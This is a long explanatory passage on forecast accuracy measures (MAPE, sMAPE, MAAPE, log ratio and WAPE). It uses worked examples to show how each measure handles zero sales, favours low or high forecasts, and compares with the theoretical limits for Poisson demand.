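
The shop forecast sales of 2 units of product B on the second day, but it sold none. The percentage error is 2 divided by 0, which has no finite value, and one such day makes the average for the whole period infinite. Even a perfect forecast of zero would have given 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler found that every measure they compared except the MASE gave infinite or undefined results for three of their series. They stressed that such series are not unusual, since intermittent demand data often include zeros and many other series include negative values.

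The problem affects new research too. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared classical methods with Google's TimesFM-3, a time-series foundation model (a large neural network that forecasts series it was not trained on). They simulated 7,200 series of nine types. In the intermittent type, a sale occurs in only 30% of periods, so the chance that all twelve hold-out values are positive is about one in two million. For two other types, they adjusted the settings before making any forecasts to keep the values positive so that percentage errors would exist, which a forecaster can't do with real data.

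Some forecasting software leaves out the days with no sales and averages the percentage errors for the rest. For Product B this gives 45.8%, and it would give the same figure if the shop had forecast 2,000 units for the second day, when it sold nothing. As *Error measures* points out, the size of that forecast would matter a great deal to a shop that orders stock to match its forecasts.

Leaving out the zeros also changes which forecast has the lowest MAPE. If a spare part sells 10 units on one day in ten and nothing on the other nine, average demand is 1 unit a day, but a forecast of 10 units every day has a MAPE of 0% because only the day with sales is included. If the software instead divides by a small number such as 0.01 whenever sales are zero, the forecast with the lowest MAPE is zero every day, with a MAPE of 10%.

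Values close to zero have a similar effect, but the software gives no warning. Suppose Product B comes in packs of 24, and the only sale on the second day is a single piece. The forecast of 2 packs, or 48 pieces, is 47 pieces too high, an error of 4,700%. The MAPE for the five days rises to 977%, and 96% of that comes from the second day, even though the miss that day was slightly smaller than the miss of 2 packs on the third day.

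One small value can also decide a comparison. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) gives an example with areas of different sizes, where every prediction is initially off by 2%. If the prediction for the smallest area gets worse and all the others improve, the MAPE rises to 2.5%. If the prediction for the largest area gets much worse and the others improve slightly, the MAPE falls to 1.97%. A score that gives large areas more weight ranks the three sets of predictions in the opposite order.

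### Percentages need a true zero

A percentage error makes sense only if zero means none of the quantity being measured. Zero sales means no sales, so a forecast of 120 units when 100 were sold is 20% too high, whether the shop counts in pieces, packs or pounds. But zero degrees Celsius is only the temperature at which water freezes, so a percentage error in temperature depends on the scale. If the forecast is 12°C and the actual temperature is 10°C, the error is 20%. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 53.6 and 50 degrees, so the error is 7.2%.

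The choice of scale can even change which forecaster looks better.

| | Actual | Forecaster X | Forecaster Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 1°C (33.8°F) | 2°C (35.6°F) | 1°C (33.8°F) |
| Warm day | 20°C (68°F) | 20°C (68°F) | 26°C (78.8°F) |
| MAPE in Celsius | | 50% | 15% |
| MAPE in Fahrenheit | | 2.7% | 7.9% |

Forecaster X was off by 1 degree Celsius on one day, and Forecaster Y by 6. X has the lower MAE on both scales, but Y has the lower MAPE in Celsius.

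Standardising the data, as many deep-learning papers do, causes the same problem because subtracting the training mean moves the zero. Product A's training mean is 98.3 units, so sales of 100 become 1.7 units above zero. Model 2's miss of 2 units on the first day was a 2% error on the original data but is a 120% error on the standardised data. Hewamalage and colleagues report seeing papers that calculate the MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1 because the researchers think of it as a general-purpose measure for time series.

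### Two kinds of asymmetry

Forecasters often describe the MAPE as asymmetric, but the word covers two separate properties.

- **Swapping the forecast and the actual value changes the score.** If the shop forecasts 150 units and sells 100, the error is 50%. If it forecasts 100 and sells 150, the error is 33%. The miss is 50 units both times, but the divisor is different.
- **Low forecasts have a maximum error and high forecasts do not.** A shop can't forecast negative sales, so the lowest possible forecast is zero, which has an error of 100%. If the shop sells 100 units, a forecast of 1,000 has an error of 900%, and a higher forecast would have a larger one.

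Despite these two properties, the MAPE penalizes high and low forecasts for the same day equally if they miss by the same amount. If the shop sells 100 units, forecasts of 50 and 150 both have an error of 50%. But the forecaster has to choose before knowing the sales, and so before knowing the divisor. If sales are equally likely to be 100 or 150, a forecast of 100 has an error of 0% or 33%, averaging 17%, while a forecast of 150 has an error of 0% or 50%, averaging 25%. The lower forecast is better under the MAPE, although the two have the same expected MAE.

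Forecasting zero every day gives a MAPE of exactly 100% on any series of positive values, because each error equals the actual value. On a volatile series, a serious forecast can have a higher MAPE than that. In Gneiting's simulation, the asset price was often extremely close to zero. A forecaster who knew the true mean for each day had a MAPE of about 26 million percent, compared with about 1.4 million percent for a fixed forecast of 0.05 and 100% for a fixed forecast of 0.0000000001.

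### The optimal forecast under MAPE

The optimal forecast follows from the result for absolute error. Let p(y) be the probability of each possible outcome y. The expected absolute percentage error of a forecast f is the sum, over all outcomes, of:

p(y) × |y − f| / y

Now divide each probability by its outcome, and let C be the total of these p(y)/y. Dividing each one by C gives a new set of probabilities that add up to 1:

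q(y) = p(y) / (y × C)

The expected absolute percentage error can then be written as:

C × [sum of q(y) × |y − f|]

The forecast does not affect C, and the part in brackets is the expected absolute error under the new probabilities. A median minimizes it, so the optimal forecast under the MAPE is the median after reweighting each outcome by 1/y. The reweighting shifts probability from high outcomes to low ones, so the optimal forecast is never above the ordinary median.

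For a fair die, the reweighting works as follows.

| Face | Probability | Probability ÷ face | New probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 13.6% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 10.2% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 8.2% | 93.2% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 6.8% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% at 2, so 2 is the optimal forecast. Its expected MAPE is 52%, compared with 61% for a forecast of 3, 71% for the true mean of 3.5 and 81% for 4. The optimal forecast for the repainted die is still 2, although its mean is 4.5.

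Sales often vary by a factor rather than by a fixed amount, so that doubling is about as likely as halving. The lognormal distribution describes this pattern. In it, the logarithm of sales, x, has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Dividing by y is the same as multiplying by e to the power −x, which changes the exponent of the normal curve to:

−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) − x = −(x − (μ − σ²))²/(2σ²) + a constant

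This is another normal curve with the same width, but its centre has moved down from μ to μ − σ². The optimal forecast is therefore exp(μ − σ²), while the median of sales is exp(μ) and the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). With a median of 100 units, the figures are:

| σ | Mean sales | Median sales | Optimal forecast under MAPE | Chance that sales exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.5 | 100 | 99.0 | 54% |
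| 0.5 | 113.3 | 100 | 77.9 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 164.9 | 100 | 36.8 | 84% |

When σ is 0.5, sales are between about 61 and 165 units on two days out of three, which is not extreme for a single product. The percentage gap between the mean and the optimal forecast depends only on σ, so it is the same for equally volatile products that sell in the hundreds or the thousands.

Gneiting's results also cover two variants. Squaring the percentage errors before averaging them lowers the optimal forecast further, to 1.64 for the die and about 69 units for the sales when σ is 0.5. Some forecasters divide by the forecast instead of the actual value, which raises the optimal forecast to the median after reweighting by y. This is 5 for the die and about 128 units for the sales.

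The same reweighting applies when a model trains on percentage errors, so the model learns to forecast low. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) shows that minimizing the MAPE is equivalent to minimizing a weighted MAE, which software that accepts weights can do by giving each observation a weight of 1/y. The follow-up, *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016), adapts a standard method for estimating medians to minimize the MAPE.

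### Stock levels

Suppose two planners forecast demand for the product with σ = 0.5. One forecasts the mean, 113 units a day, and has an expected MAPE of 50%. The other forecasts 78 units a day and has an expected MAPE of 38%. A manager who judges the planners by MAPE will prefer the second, whose forecasts for a 30-day month total about 2,340 units when customers will want about 3,400. If the shop orders 2,340 units at the start of the month, it will typically run out after about three weeks.

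Planners who know that MAPE favors low forecasts have a reason to game it. *Error measures* describes how a forecaster might apply a "fudge factor", cutting every forecast from the software by, for example, 10%. The harm depends on how the company turns forecasts into orders. Most companies add a safety stock, but it will not make up the shortfall if they calculate it on the assumption that forecasts are right on average.

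Choosing between models by MAPE has the same effect, even if nobody intends it. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2015) reports that the MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low, and that few practitioners know this. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* compares several ways of combining analysts' stock-price forecasts into one. Methods that always gave a lower figure than the mean or median of the forecasts generally scored better on percentage errors. Methods that always gave a higher figure ranked better when errors were divided by the forecast.

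A much more accurate model can overcome this bias, and the bias is negligible for steady series. For Product A, whose sales ranged from 80 to 120, the fixed forecast with the lowest MAPE over the five days is the mean, 100.

### Why forecasters use it

*Tumbling dice* (2011), a post by the statistical software company SAS, called the MAPE the most commonly used measure of forecasting performance and "for good reason, the most disparaged". Gneiting tabulated four surveys of businesses and organisations that show how it became so common.

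| Survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and Armstrong, 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| Mentzer and Kahn, 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| McCarthy and colleagues, 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| Fildes and Goodwin, 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

Botchkarev also compiled these surveys, with somewhat different figures for 1982. According to Gneiting, percentage errors are popular because businesses mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, none of which can be negative. Researchers used them less. Of 57 papers that reported forecast accuracy in two forecasting journals in 2008, 44 used squared error and 13 used percentage error.

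Later surveys suggest that the MAPE stayed popular in business, though they are harder to interpret. Weller and Crone (2012), in *Supply Chain Forecasting*, asked 200 manufacturers for their forecast error "measured as MAPE". For single products one month ahead, the average answer was 40% and the median was 31%. But Weller and Crone suspect that some companies reported their accuracy instead of their error, which would explain several answers above 80%. The survey form also accepted only answers from 0% to 100%, so companies could not report a MAPE above 100%, which is quite possible for slow-moving products.

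A survey by the consultancy Demand Planning, published in 2012, found that 67% of respondents used either the MAPE or its weighted form, according to SmartData Collective's *more forecasting benchmarks*. A Demand Planning newsletter, apparently about the same survey, gives 52% for the weighted form alone, which divides total error by total sales. If it is the same survey, many of the people counted as MAPE users were using a measure with different properties. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, a post by the forecasting software company Blue Yonder, cites a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner in which the MAPE was still the most popular measure for sales and operations planning.

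The main argument for the MAPE is that it is easy to understand. A manager can grasp that forecasts miss by 12% on average without further explanation, while an MSE of 200 means little to most people. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, which criticizes the MAPE, acknowledges that its own score for areas of different sizes has no intuitive interpretation.

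MAPE also allows comparisons between products of different size. This suits a business in which a miss of 100 units on sales of 1,000 matters about as much as a miss of 10 on sales of 100. In the M-competition data, rankings by MAPE were more stable from one sample of series to another than rankings by RMSE.

Whether a MAPE is good depends on how hard the series is to predict, so SAS's *More on forecasting benchmarks* (2012) recommends comparing it with the MAPE of a naive forecast on the company's own data, not with an industry-wide target.

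The MAPE therefore works well for a series of positive values that vary little compared with their average, such as a supermarket chain's total weekly sales. Blue Yonder argues that such cases are becoming rarer because companies now forecast each product in each shop on each day, where sales are often only a few units.

### The logarithm of the ratio

Tofallis proposed replacing the percentage with the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual value:

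ln(f / y)

The natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value is zero for a perfect forecast. Forecasting 150 and selling 100 gives 0.405, and forecasting 100 and selling 150 gives −0.405, so swapping the two changes only the sign. Forecasts of double and half the actual value have errors of equal size. Unlike with MAPE, low forecasts have no maximum error, because the logarithm falls without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

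A forecaster can get a single score by squaring these logarithms and averaging them. The optimal forecast is then the geometric mean, as for any squared error on logarithms. For the lognormal sales with σ = 0.5, that is 100 units, which is 12% below the mean of 113, whereas the optimal forecast under the MAPE is 31% below it. In simulations where the random variation grew with the size of the values, Tofallis found this measure far better than the MAPE at selecting the right model.

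However, the score is harder to interpret. On Product A, the mean squared log ratio is 0.021 for Model 1 and 0.039 for Model 2. A manager has to take the square root and then undo the logarithm to find that the models typically miss by factors of 1.15 and 1.22. Model 1 now scores better, because squaring gives a large weight to Model 2's forecast of 58 on a day with sales of 90.

The measure still can't handle intermittent demand, because the logarithm is undefined if either the forecast or the actual value is zero. It also does little to reduce the influence of values near zero. In the Product B example, the day a customer bought one piece accounts for 93% of the total squared log ratio, compared with 96% of the total percentage error.

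Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, written for researchers who model Earth's radiation belts, recommends taking medians instead. Its accuracy measure, the median symmetric accuracy, converts the median size of the log ratios back into a percentage. On Product A, Model 1 scores 11.1% and Model 2 scores 2.0%. These percentages are easy to read and one extreme day can't dominate them, but Model 2's large miss on the fifth day doesn't affect its score.

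### The arctangent

Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, took a different approach, intended for series with zeros. Imagine a right-angled triangle whose base is the actual value and whose height is the absolute error. The absolute percentage error is the slope of the long side, and Kim and Kim use its angle instead. The average of these angles is the mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE):

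MAAPE = [arctan(|e₁/y₁|) + … + arctan(|eₙ/yₙ|)] / n

As the actual value shrinks towards zero, the slope grows without limit, but the angle only approaches 90 degrees (1.571 radians), so one day can never add more than that to the total. For small errors, the angle in radians almost equals the slope, so the results for Product A are close to the MAPE divided by 100.

| Measure | Product A: Model 1 | Product A: Model 2 | Product B | Optimal forecast for a fair die |
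|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 12.37% | 8.71% | Infinite | 2 |
| Mean squared log ratio | 0.021 | 0.039 | Infinite | 3.0 |
| MAAPE | 0.122 | 0.084 | 0.628 | 3 |

The MAAPE gives Product B a finite score and lowers the forecast for the die less than the MAPE does. However, an average angle of 0.628 radians is no easier for a manager to interpret than a logarithm. *MAAPE*, a page in the documentation for the permetrics software library of accuracy measures, notes that some programs multiply the result by 100, which makes it look like a percentage, although it is not one.

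The limit also means that on a day with no sales, every forecast above zero has an error of 90 degrees, so a forecast of 2 units scores the same as a forecast of 2,000. If the forecast is also zero, the calculation divides 0 by 0, and the software has to use some convention. If it counts the error as zero, the forecast with the lowest average error for the spare part that sells 10 units on one day in ten is zero every day, and a shop that followed it would never stock the part.

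## Two changes to the percentage error: sMAPE and WAPE

The MAPE breaks down because it divides each error by one day's sales, which may be tiny or zero. Forecasters had tried two other divisors long before the arctangent. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up the absolute errors for the whole period and divides the sum by total sales.

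### How sMAPE works

For positive actual values and forecasts, the formula is:

sMAPE = 200% × [ |e₁|/(y₁ + f₁) + … + |eₙ|/(yₙ + fₙ) ] / n

The 200% is there because the average of y and f is half their sum, and dividing by a half doubles the result.

| Hold-out day | Model 1: absolute error | Model 1: average of forecast and actual | Model 1: score | Model 2: absolute error | Model 2: average of forecast and actual | Model 2: score |
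|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 2 | 99 | 2.02% |
| 2 | 20 | 110 | 18.18% | 2 | 119 | 1.68% |
| 3 | 20 | 90 | 22.22% | 2 | 81 | 2.47% |
| 4 | 10 | 105 | 9.52% | 2 | 109 | 1.83% |
| 5 | 10 | 95 | 10.53% | 32 | 74 | 43.24% |
| Mean | | | 12.09% | | | 10.25% |

Model 2 still has the lower error, but by a smaller margin than under the MAPE, where the scores were 12.37% and 8.71%. Model 2's forecast of 58 on the fifth day was far too low, which lowered the divisor from 90 to 74 and raised that day's score from 36% to 43%.

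### One name, several formulas

In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Rob Hyndman traces how successive writers changed the sMAPE formula. Armstrong proposed it in 1985 as the "adjusted MAPE". Flores halved it in 1986. Makridakis introduced the name "symmetric MAPE" in 1993 and took the absolute value of the whole divisor. Chen and Yang, in an unpublished 2004 paper, took the absolute values of the actual value and the forecast separately.

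The table applies each formula to Model 1 and to a single case with a negative forecast, such as a business that forecast a loss of 3 and made a profit of 1.

| Version | Score for one forecast | Model 1 on Product A | Actual 1, forecast −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985), and the M3 competition | 200% × \|e\| / (y + f) | 12.09% | −400% |
| Flores (1986) | 100% × \|e\| / (y + f) | 6.05% | −200% |
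| Makridakis (1993) | 200% × \|e\| / \|y + f\| | 12.09% | 400% |
| Chen and Yang (2004) | 2 × \|e\| / (\|y\| + \|f\|) | 0.121 | 2 |

Armstrong gave the range of his measure as 0 to 200, and Flores gave 100 as the upper limit of the halved version. These limits hold only if no value is negative. Otherwise the sum of y and f can be negative or close to zero, and the score can take any value. Only Chen and Yang's version always stays between 0 and 2, and Hyndman calls it the most sensible of the set.

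When every value is positive, the versions of sMAPE differ only by the factor of 2 and the percent sign. xskillscore, a software library for scoring forecasts, leaves out the 2, so its scores can't exceed 100%. permetrics' *SMAPE* lists four versions, one with a ceiling of 200% and another with a ceiling of 2. A paper that reports 6% and a paper that reports 12% may therefore describe equally accurate forecasts. If a score is above 100%, readers can tell that the researchers used the factor of 2, but they can't tell which formula produced a score of 100% or less.

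Even the best-known published sMAPE scores are uncertain. The M3 competition, whose results appeared in 2000, compared methods on 3,003 series. All the actual values were positive, but some forecasts were negative, so the choice of formula affects the results. Hyndman tried every definition and could not reproduce the published scores.

### In what sense it is symmetric

Makridakis wanted a measure that would not change when the forecast and the actual value were swapped. Swapping a forecast of 100 and an actual value of 150 raises the MAPE from 33% to 50%, but the sMAPE is 40% either way.

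Goodwin and Lawton objected in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999) that the new measure treats high and low forecasts of the same outcome differently. If the shop sells 100 units, forecasts of 110 and 90 both miss by 10 and both have a percentage error of 10%. Their sMAPE scores are:

- forecast of 110: 200% × 10 / 210 = 9.52%
- forecast of 90: 200% × 10 / 190 = 10.53%

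The gap widens with the size of the miss. A forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 66.7%.

sMAPE gives the same score to forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the forecast f turns each score into 200% × |r − 1| / (r + 1), where r is the actual value divided by f. Replacing r by 1/r leaves this unchanged, so forecasts of half and double the actual value both score 66.7%. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, illustrate the same property with the lowest possible forecast, zero, and the highest, infinity, which both score 200%. They still find it more natural to compare forecasts that are equally far from the actual value, and sMAPE gives those different scores.

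Hewamalage and colleagues mention that sMAPE's heavier penalty on low forecasts may suit businesses for which a shortage costs more than a surplus, but the size of the penalty does not depend on those costs. When sales are 100, sMAPE penalises a forecast that is 10 units too low 11% more than one that is 10 units too high, whether a lost sale costs the shop a little more than an unsold unit or ten times as much. Hyndman considers the whole argument about symmetry unhelpful, because whether symmetry matters depends on the problem.

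### Days without sales

sMAPE gives a finite score on a day with no sales if the forecast is above zero. The actual value is then 0 and the error equals the forecast, so the score is 200% × f / f, which is 200% whatever the forecast was. On Product B, the five days score 0%, 200%, 66.7%, 66.7% and 40%, an average of 74.7%. The second day, when the shop forecast 2 units and sold none, supplies more than half of the total, and a forecast of 2,000 units would have contributed exactly as much. If the forecast is also zero, the formula divides 0 by 0.

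Most software gives a perfect score to a forecast of zero on a day with no sales, which favors forecasting zero. For the spare part that sells 10 units on one day in ten, a forecast of zero every day scores 200% on the day with a sale and 0% on the other nine, an average of 20%. Forecasting the true mean, 1 unit a day, averages 196%. Kolassa (2026) subtitles his paper *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* "Unnecessary or Dangerous", though he notes that the sMAPE looks at first like the better choice for products that sell slowly, because it avoids the MAPE's division by zero.

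One repair, the modified sMAPE or msMAPE, stops the divisor from falling below a fixed minimum. In the version that Hewamalage and colleagues describe, the score is:

200% × |e| / [the larger of |y| + |f| + 0.1 and 0.6]

With no sales and a forecast of 0.1 packs, sMAPE gives 200% and this version gives 33%, which is a fairer result for a forecast that was nearly right. However, the minimum is a fixed number of units, so if the shop counts pieces instead of packs of 24, the same forecast becomes 2.4 pieces and its score rises to 192%. This version therefore loses the independence from units that was the reason for using a percentage. Hewamalage and colleagues also object that nobody has worked out the measure's statistical properties.

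### The optimal forecast under sMAPE

For a fair die, the expected scores are:

| Forecast | Expected sMAPE |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.8% |
| 3 | 47.5% |
| 3.5 | 47.1% |
| 4 | 46.2% |
| 5 | 51.6% |

Under sMAPE, the best forecast of the die roll is 4, above the mean of 3.5, whereas under MAPE it is 2. Because sMAPE has a ceiling, each score rises quickly for small misses and then levels off, so being close to several outcomes lowers the average more than avoiding a large miss on the others. The score depends on the ratio of forecast to outcome, and the faces 4, 5 and 6 are closer together in ratio than 1, 2 and 3.

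Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that sMAPE may lead forecasters to choose models that forecast slightly too high, but this depends on the shape of the distribution. For the lognormal sales in the previous section, with a median of 100 units and σ = 0.5, outcomes at half and double the median are equally likely. A forecast of 100 units has the same sMAPE in both cases, so the optimal forecast is the median. That is well above the MAPE's optimal forecast of 78 units but below the mean of 113. For the spare part, the optimal forecast under sMAPE is zero. Someone who receives a forecast tuned to sMAPE can't tell whether it is too high or too low without knowing how sales vary.

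SAS describes an article by Kolassa and Martin (2011) that tested sMAPE and three alternatives on rolls of a die, which average 3.5, and found that each could reward a biased forecast. The best-scoring forecast is 4 if you divide by the larger of the forecast and the actual value, 3 if you cap each percentage error at 100%, and 5 if you divide by the forecast.

### The case for keeping sMAPE

sMAPE owes much of its standing to forecasting competitions. The M3 competition used it as a main measure in place of the MAPE. The M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, averaged it with the MASE to rank the entrants. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) give the correlation between the two measures as about 0.90, and add that they can still rank methods differently. *The M4 Competition* expresses its best-known result in sMAPE: a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning methods was close to 10% more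 accurate than the organisers' combination benchmark. This is a relative gain. If the benchmark had scored 12%, for example, the hybrid would have scored a little under 11%.

Hyndman thinks the only reason to use sMAPE is to compare a new method with those results. He considers this a weak reason, because the M3 forecasts are public and a researcher can score them again with any measure. He prefers the MAPE where it makes sense and the MASE otherwise.

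Chen and colleagues see an advantage in the ceiling, because a single extreme error can't dominate the average. But the ceiling also makes very large misses almost indistinguishable. If the shop sells 100 units, a forecast of 1,000 scores 164% and a forecast of 10,000 scores 196%, although the second would leave eleven times as many unsold units.

Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, offer a theoretical argument. Measurements are never exact, so they treat the recorded value and the forecast as two estimates of an unknown true value. They then look for the smallest percentage tolerance that lets both estimates be right. For 100 and 150 it is 20%, because 100 is 20% below 125 and 150 is 20% above it. In general, the smallest tolerance is:

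|y − f| / (y + f)

This is half of the usual sMAPE score. The argument suits quantities that are hard to measure, such as river flow. It is less convincing for a shop whose till records sales almost exactly, because only the forecast is an estimate.

Kreinovich and colleagues also wrongly claim that the geometric mean is the best compromise between two forecasts under this score. They found the point where the slope of the total score is zero but did not check whether it was a minimum. For the values 1 and 4, the geometric mean of 2 gives a total of 0.667, the worst of any choice between them, while choosing either 1 or 4 gives 0.6. For the same reason, if sales are equally likely to be 100 or 150, forecasting either number has an expected sMAPE of 20%, slightly better than any forecast in between.

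### WAPE and its two identities

WAPE keeps the percentage but drops the separate division for each day:

WAPE = 100% × (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / (y₁ + … + yₙ)

Model 1's absolute errors on Product A total 60 units and sales total 500, so its WAPE is 12%. Model 2's errors total 40 units, so its WAPE is 8%. On Product B, the errors total 6 units and sales total 10, so the WAPE is 60%.

Dividing the top and the bottom by n changes nothing, but it turns the total error into the MAE and total sales into average sales:

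WAPE = MAE / mean of the actual values

For Model 1, this is 12 / 100. WAPE is also an average of the daily percentage errors, weighted by each day's share of total sales. The first day's weight is y₁ / (y₁ + … + yₙ). Multiplying this by the day's percentage error, |e₁| / y₁, cancels y₁ and leaves |e₁| / (y₁ + … + yₙ). Adding these terms for all the days gives the formula for WAPE.

| Hold-out day | Share of Product A's sales | Model 1: percentage error | Contribution to WAPE |
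|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 24% | 16.67% | 4% |
| 3 | 16% | 25.00% | 4% |
| 4 | 22% | 9.09% | 2% |
| 5 | 18% | 11.11% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 12% |

Model 1 missed by 20 units on both the second and the third day, and each miss now contributes 4 points. Under the MAPE, the miss on the slower day counted 1.5 times as much. This matters for seasonal series because, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, the MAPE gives less weight to errors at peaks, such as the highest electricity demand of the day, and these may be the most expensive errors.

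The measure has many names. Kolassa and Schütz (2007), in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE*, name it after the first identity, since MAD is another name for the MAE. Others call it the weighted MAPE (WMAPE or wMAPE) or the normalised MAE. Machine-learning papers often use normalised deviation (ND) for the version that adds up errors and sales across all series in a dataset instead of scoring each series separately.

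The same name can also refer to different calculations. *Error measures* notes that a company could weight the percentage errors by cost or profit margin instead of sales. The result would still be a weighted MAPE, but it would no longer equal the MAE divided by mean sales. Some researchers divide the MAE by mean sales in the training period. For Model 1 that gives 12.2% instead of 12%, but the difference can be large if sales have shifted since that period.

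### What WAPE rewards

The total of the actual values is the same for every model tested on the same days, so WAPE always ranks models on a series in the same order as the MAE. Over a long period, the median is the optimal forecast for WAPE.

Over a very short period, the optimal forecast can be lower than the median. With a single day, WAPE is identical to MAPE, so the best forecast for one roll of a die is 2. If the score covers two rolls, the best forecast is 3, the lowest of the die's medians. Low totals still inflate the score a little, but this effect shrinks as the period gets longer.

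Kolassa and Schütz say that one advantage of the ratio is that it does not bias the choice between methods. It avoids the MAPE's strong pull towards low forecasts, but it rewards forecasting the median, which can also be far from the mean. For the lognormal sales with σ = 0.5, a planner judged by WAPE would still forecast 100 units a day when customers want 113 on average. *Error measures*, a later textbook chapter that Kolassa co-wrote, warns that all scaled versions of the MAE are useless for comparing point forecasts of slow-moving products.

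For the spare part, a forecast of zero every day has a WAPE of exactly 100%, because the errors add up to total sales. A forecast of the true mean, 1 unit a day, is off by 1 unit on nine days and by 9 units on the tenth. Those errors total 18 units on sales of 10, a WAPE of 180%.

Squaring the errors reverses this ranking. The RMSE divided by mean sales is 300% for the forecast of 1 unit and 316% for the forecast of zero, so the mean is the better forecast by this measure. Hewamalage and colleagues also list the WRMSPE, which is the square root of the ratio of total squared error to total sales. As they write the formula, it still depends on the units. Switching from packs of 24 to single pieces multiplies the score by about 4.9.

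WAPE is defined as long as the product sold at least once during the test. A slow mover may not meet this condition in a short test. The spare part has a 48% chance of selling nothing in a given week and a 4% chance of selling nothing in thirty days.

### Trends and averages near zero

A single divisor for the whole period works well if sales stay at roughly the same level. Suppose a new product sells 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 units on its first five days. A model forecasts half the actual figure on each of the first four days and is exactly right on the fifth. Its MAPE is 40%, but its WAPE is 24% because more than half of the sales came on the fifth day. A manager interested in total volume may prefer WAPE, but it gives little idea of how the model did on a typical day.

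A fall in sales has the opposite effect. If a product sells 100 units on each of five days, a miss of 20 on the first day adds 4 percentage points to the WAPE. If sales are 100 on the first two days and then drop to 10, the same miss adds 8.7 percentage points. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest dividing by an average over a moving window instead, though the forecaster then has to choose the window's length.

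WAPE also fails when positive and negative values nearly cancel, leaving an average close to zero. Suppose a business has daily cash flows of 100, −90, 80, −95 and 15, and its forecasts miss by 10 each day. The flows add up to only 10, so the total error of 50 is 500% of the total. Hewamalage and colleagues ignore the signs in the divisor of their formula, which gives a total of 380 and a WAPE of 13%.

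Ignoring signs doesn't help if the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The WAPE, like the MAPE, then depends on which of the two scales the forecaster uses.

### What counts as a good WAPE

Customers' decisions are partly random, so there is a minimum WAPE that no forecaster can beat except by luck. This minimum is much higher for products that sell slowly, so a WAPE of 60%, like Product B's, may not mean the forecast is bad.

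Suppose many customers visit a shop each day, and each has a small, independent chance of buying one unit of a product. Sales then closely follow the Poisson distribution. If average sales are λ units a day, the probability of selling k units is:

P(k) = exp(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

If the forecaster knows λ exactly and λ is a whole number, the best forecast is λ, because it is both the mean and the median. Because λ is the mean, misses above and below it are equal in size on average, so the expected absolute error is twice the part that comes from days with sales below λ.

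With λ = 1, sales fall below the mean only on days with no sales, when the error is 1 unit. The probability of such a day is exp(−1) = 0.368, so the expected absolute error is 2 × 0.368 = 0.736 units. Dividing by the mean of 1 gives a WAPE of 74%.

The same reasoning works for any whole number. The formula for P(k) implies that k × P(k) = λ × P(k − 1), so the contribution of each day with k sales can be rewritten:

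(λ − k) × P(k) = λ × [P(k) − P(k − 1)]

Adding these up from k = 0 to λ − 1 cancels everything except λ × P(λ − 1), which equals λ × P(λ). Doubling this and dividing by the mean leaves:

best possible WAPE = 2 × P(λ)

This is twice the probability of selling exactly the average number of units.

| Average sales per day | Best forecast | Expected absolute error | Best possible WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
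| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 74% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.08 | 54% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.56 | 39% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.50 | 25% |
| 100 | 100 | 7.97 | 8% |

For larger averages, the limit is close to 80% divided by the square root of λ, so it halves when average sales quadruple. Below about 0.69 units a day, the median is zero and the best WAPE is 100%. The limit is also lower for longer periods. A product that sells an average of 1 unit a day sells an average of 7 a week, so its limit is 74% for daily forecasts and 30% for weekly ones.

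By this standard, the forecast for Product B is nearly as good as it could be. It scored 60%, and the limit for a product that sells about 2 units a day is 54%. Model 1's 12% on Product A is proportionally further from its limit of 8%. Five days of data are too few to be sure, but the example shows how little we can learn about a forecast's quality from the raw percentage alone.

In *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues call comparing such percentages directly the "naïve scaling trap". They consider about 70% excellent for a product that sells 1 unit a day, but 20% disappointing for one that sells 100. To demonstrate the trap, they took the sales data from M5, a later competition in the same series, and constructed artificial forecasts that were as good as the Poisson distribution allows in every department. The WAPE was still 37% for one food department,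 50% for a household department and 77% for a hobby department. An analyst comparing these figures would have concluded that the hobby forecasts needed work. The order was reversed by MAE, so an analyst using that measure would have chosen the food department instead.

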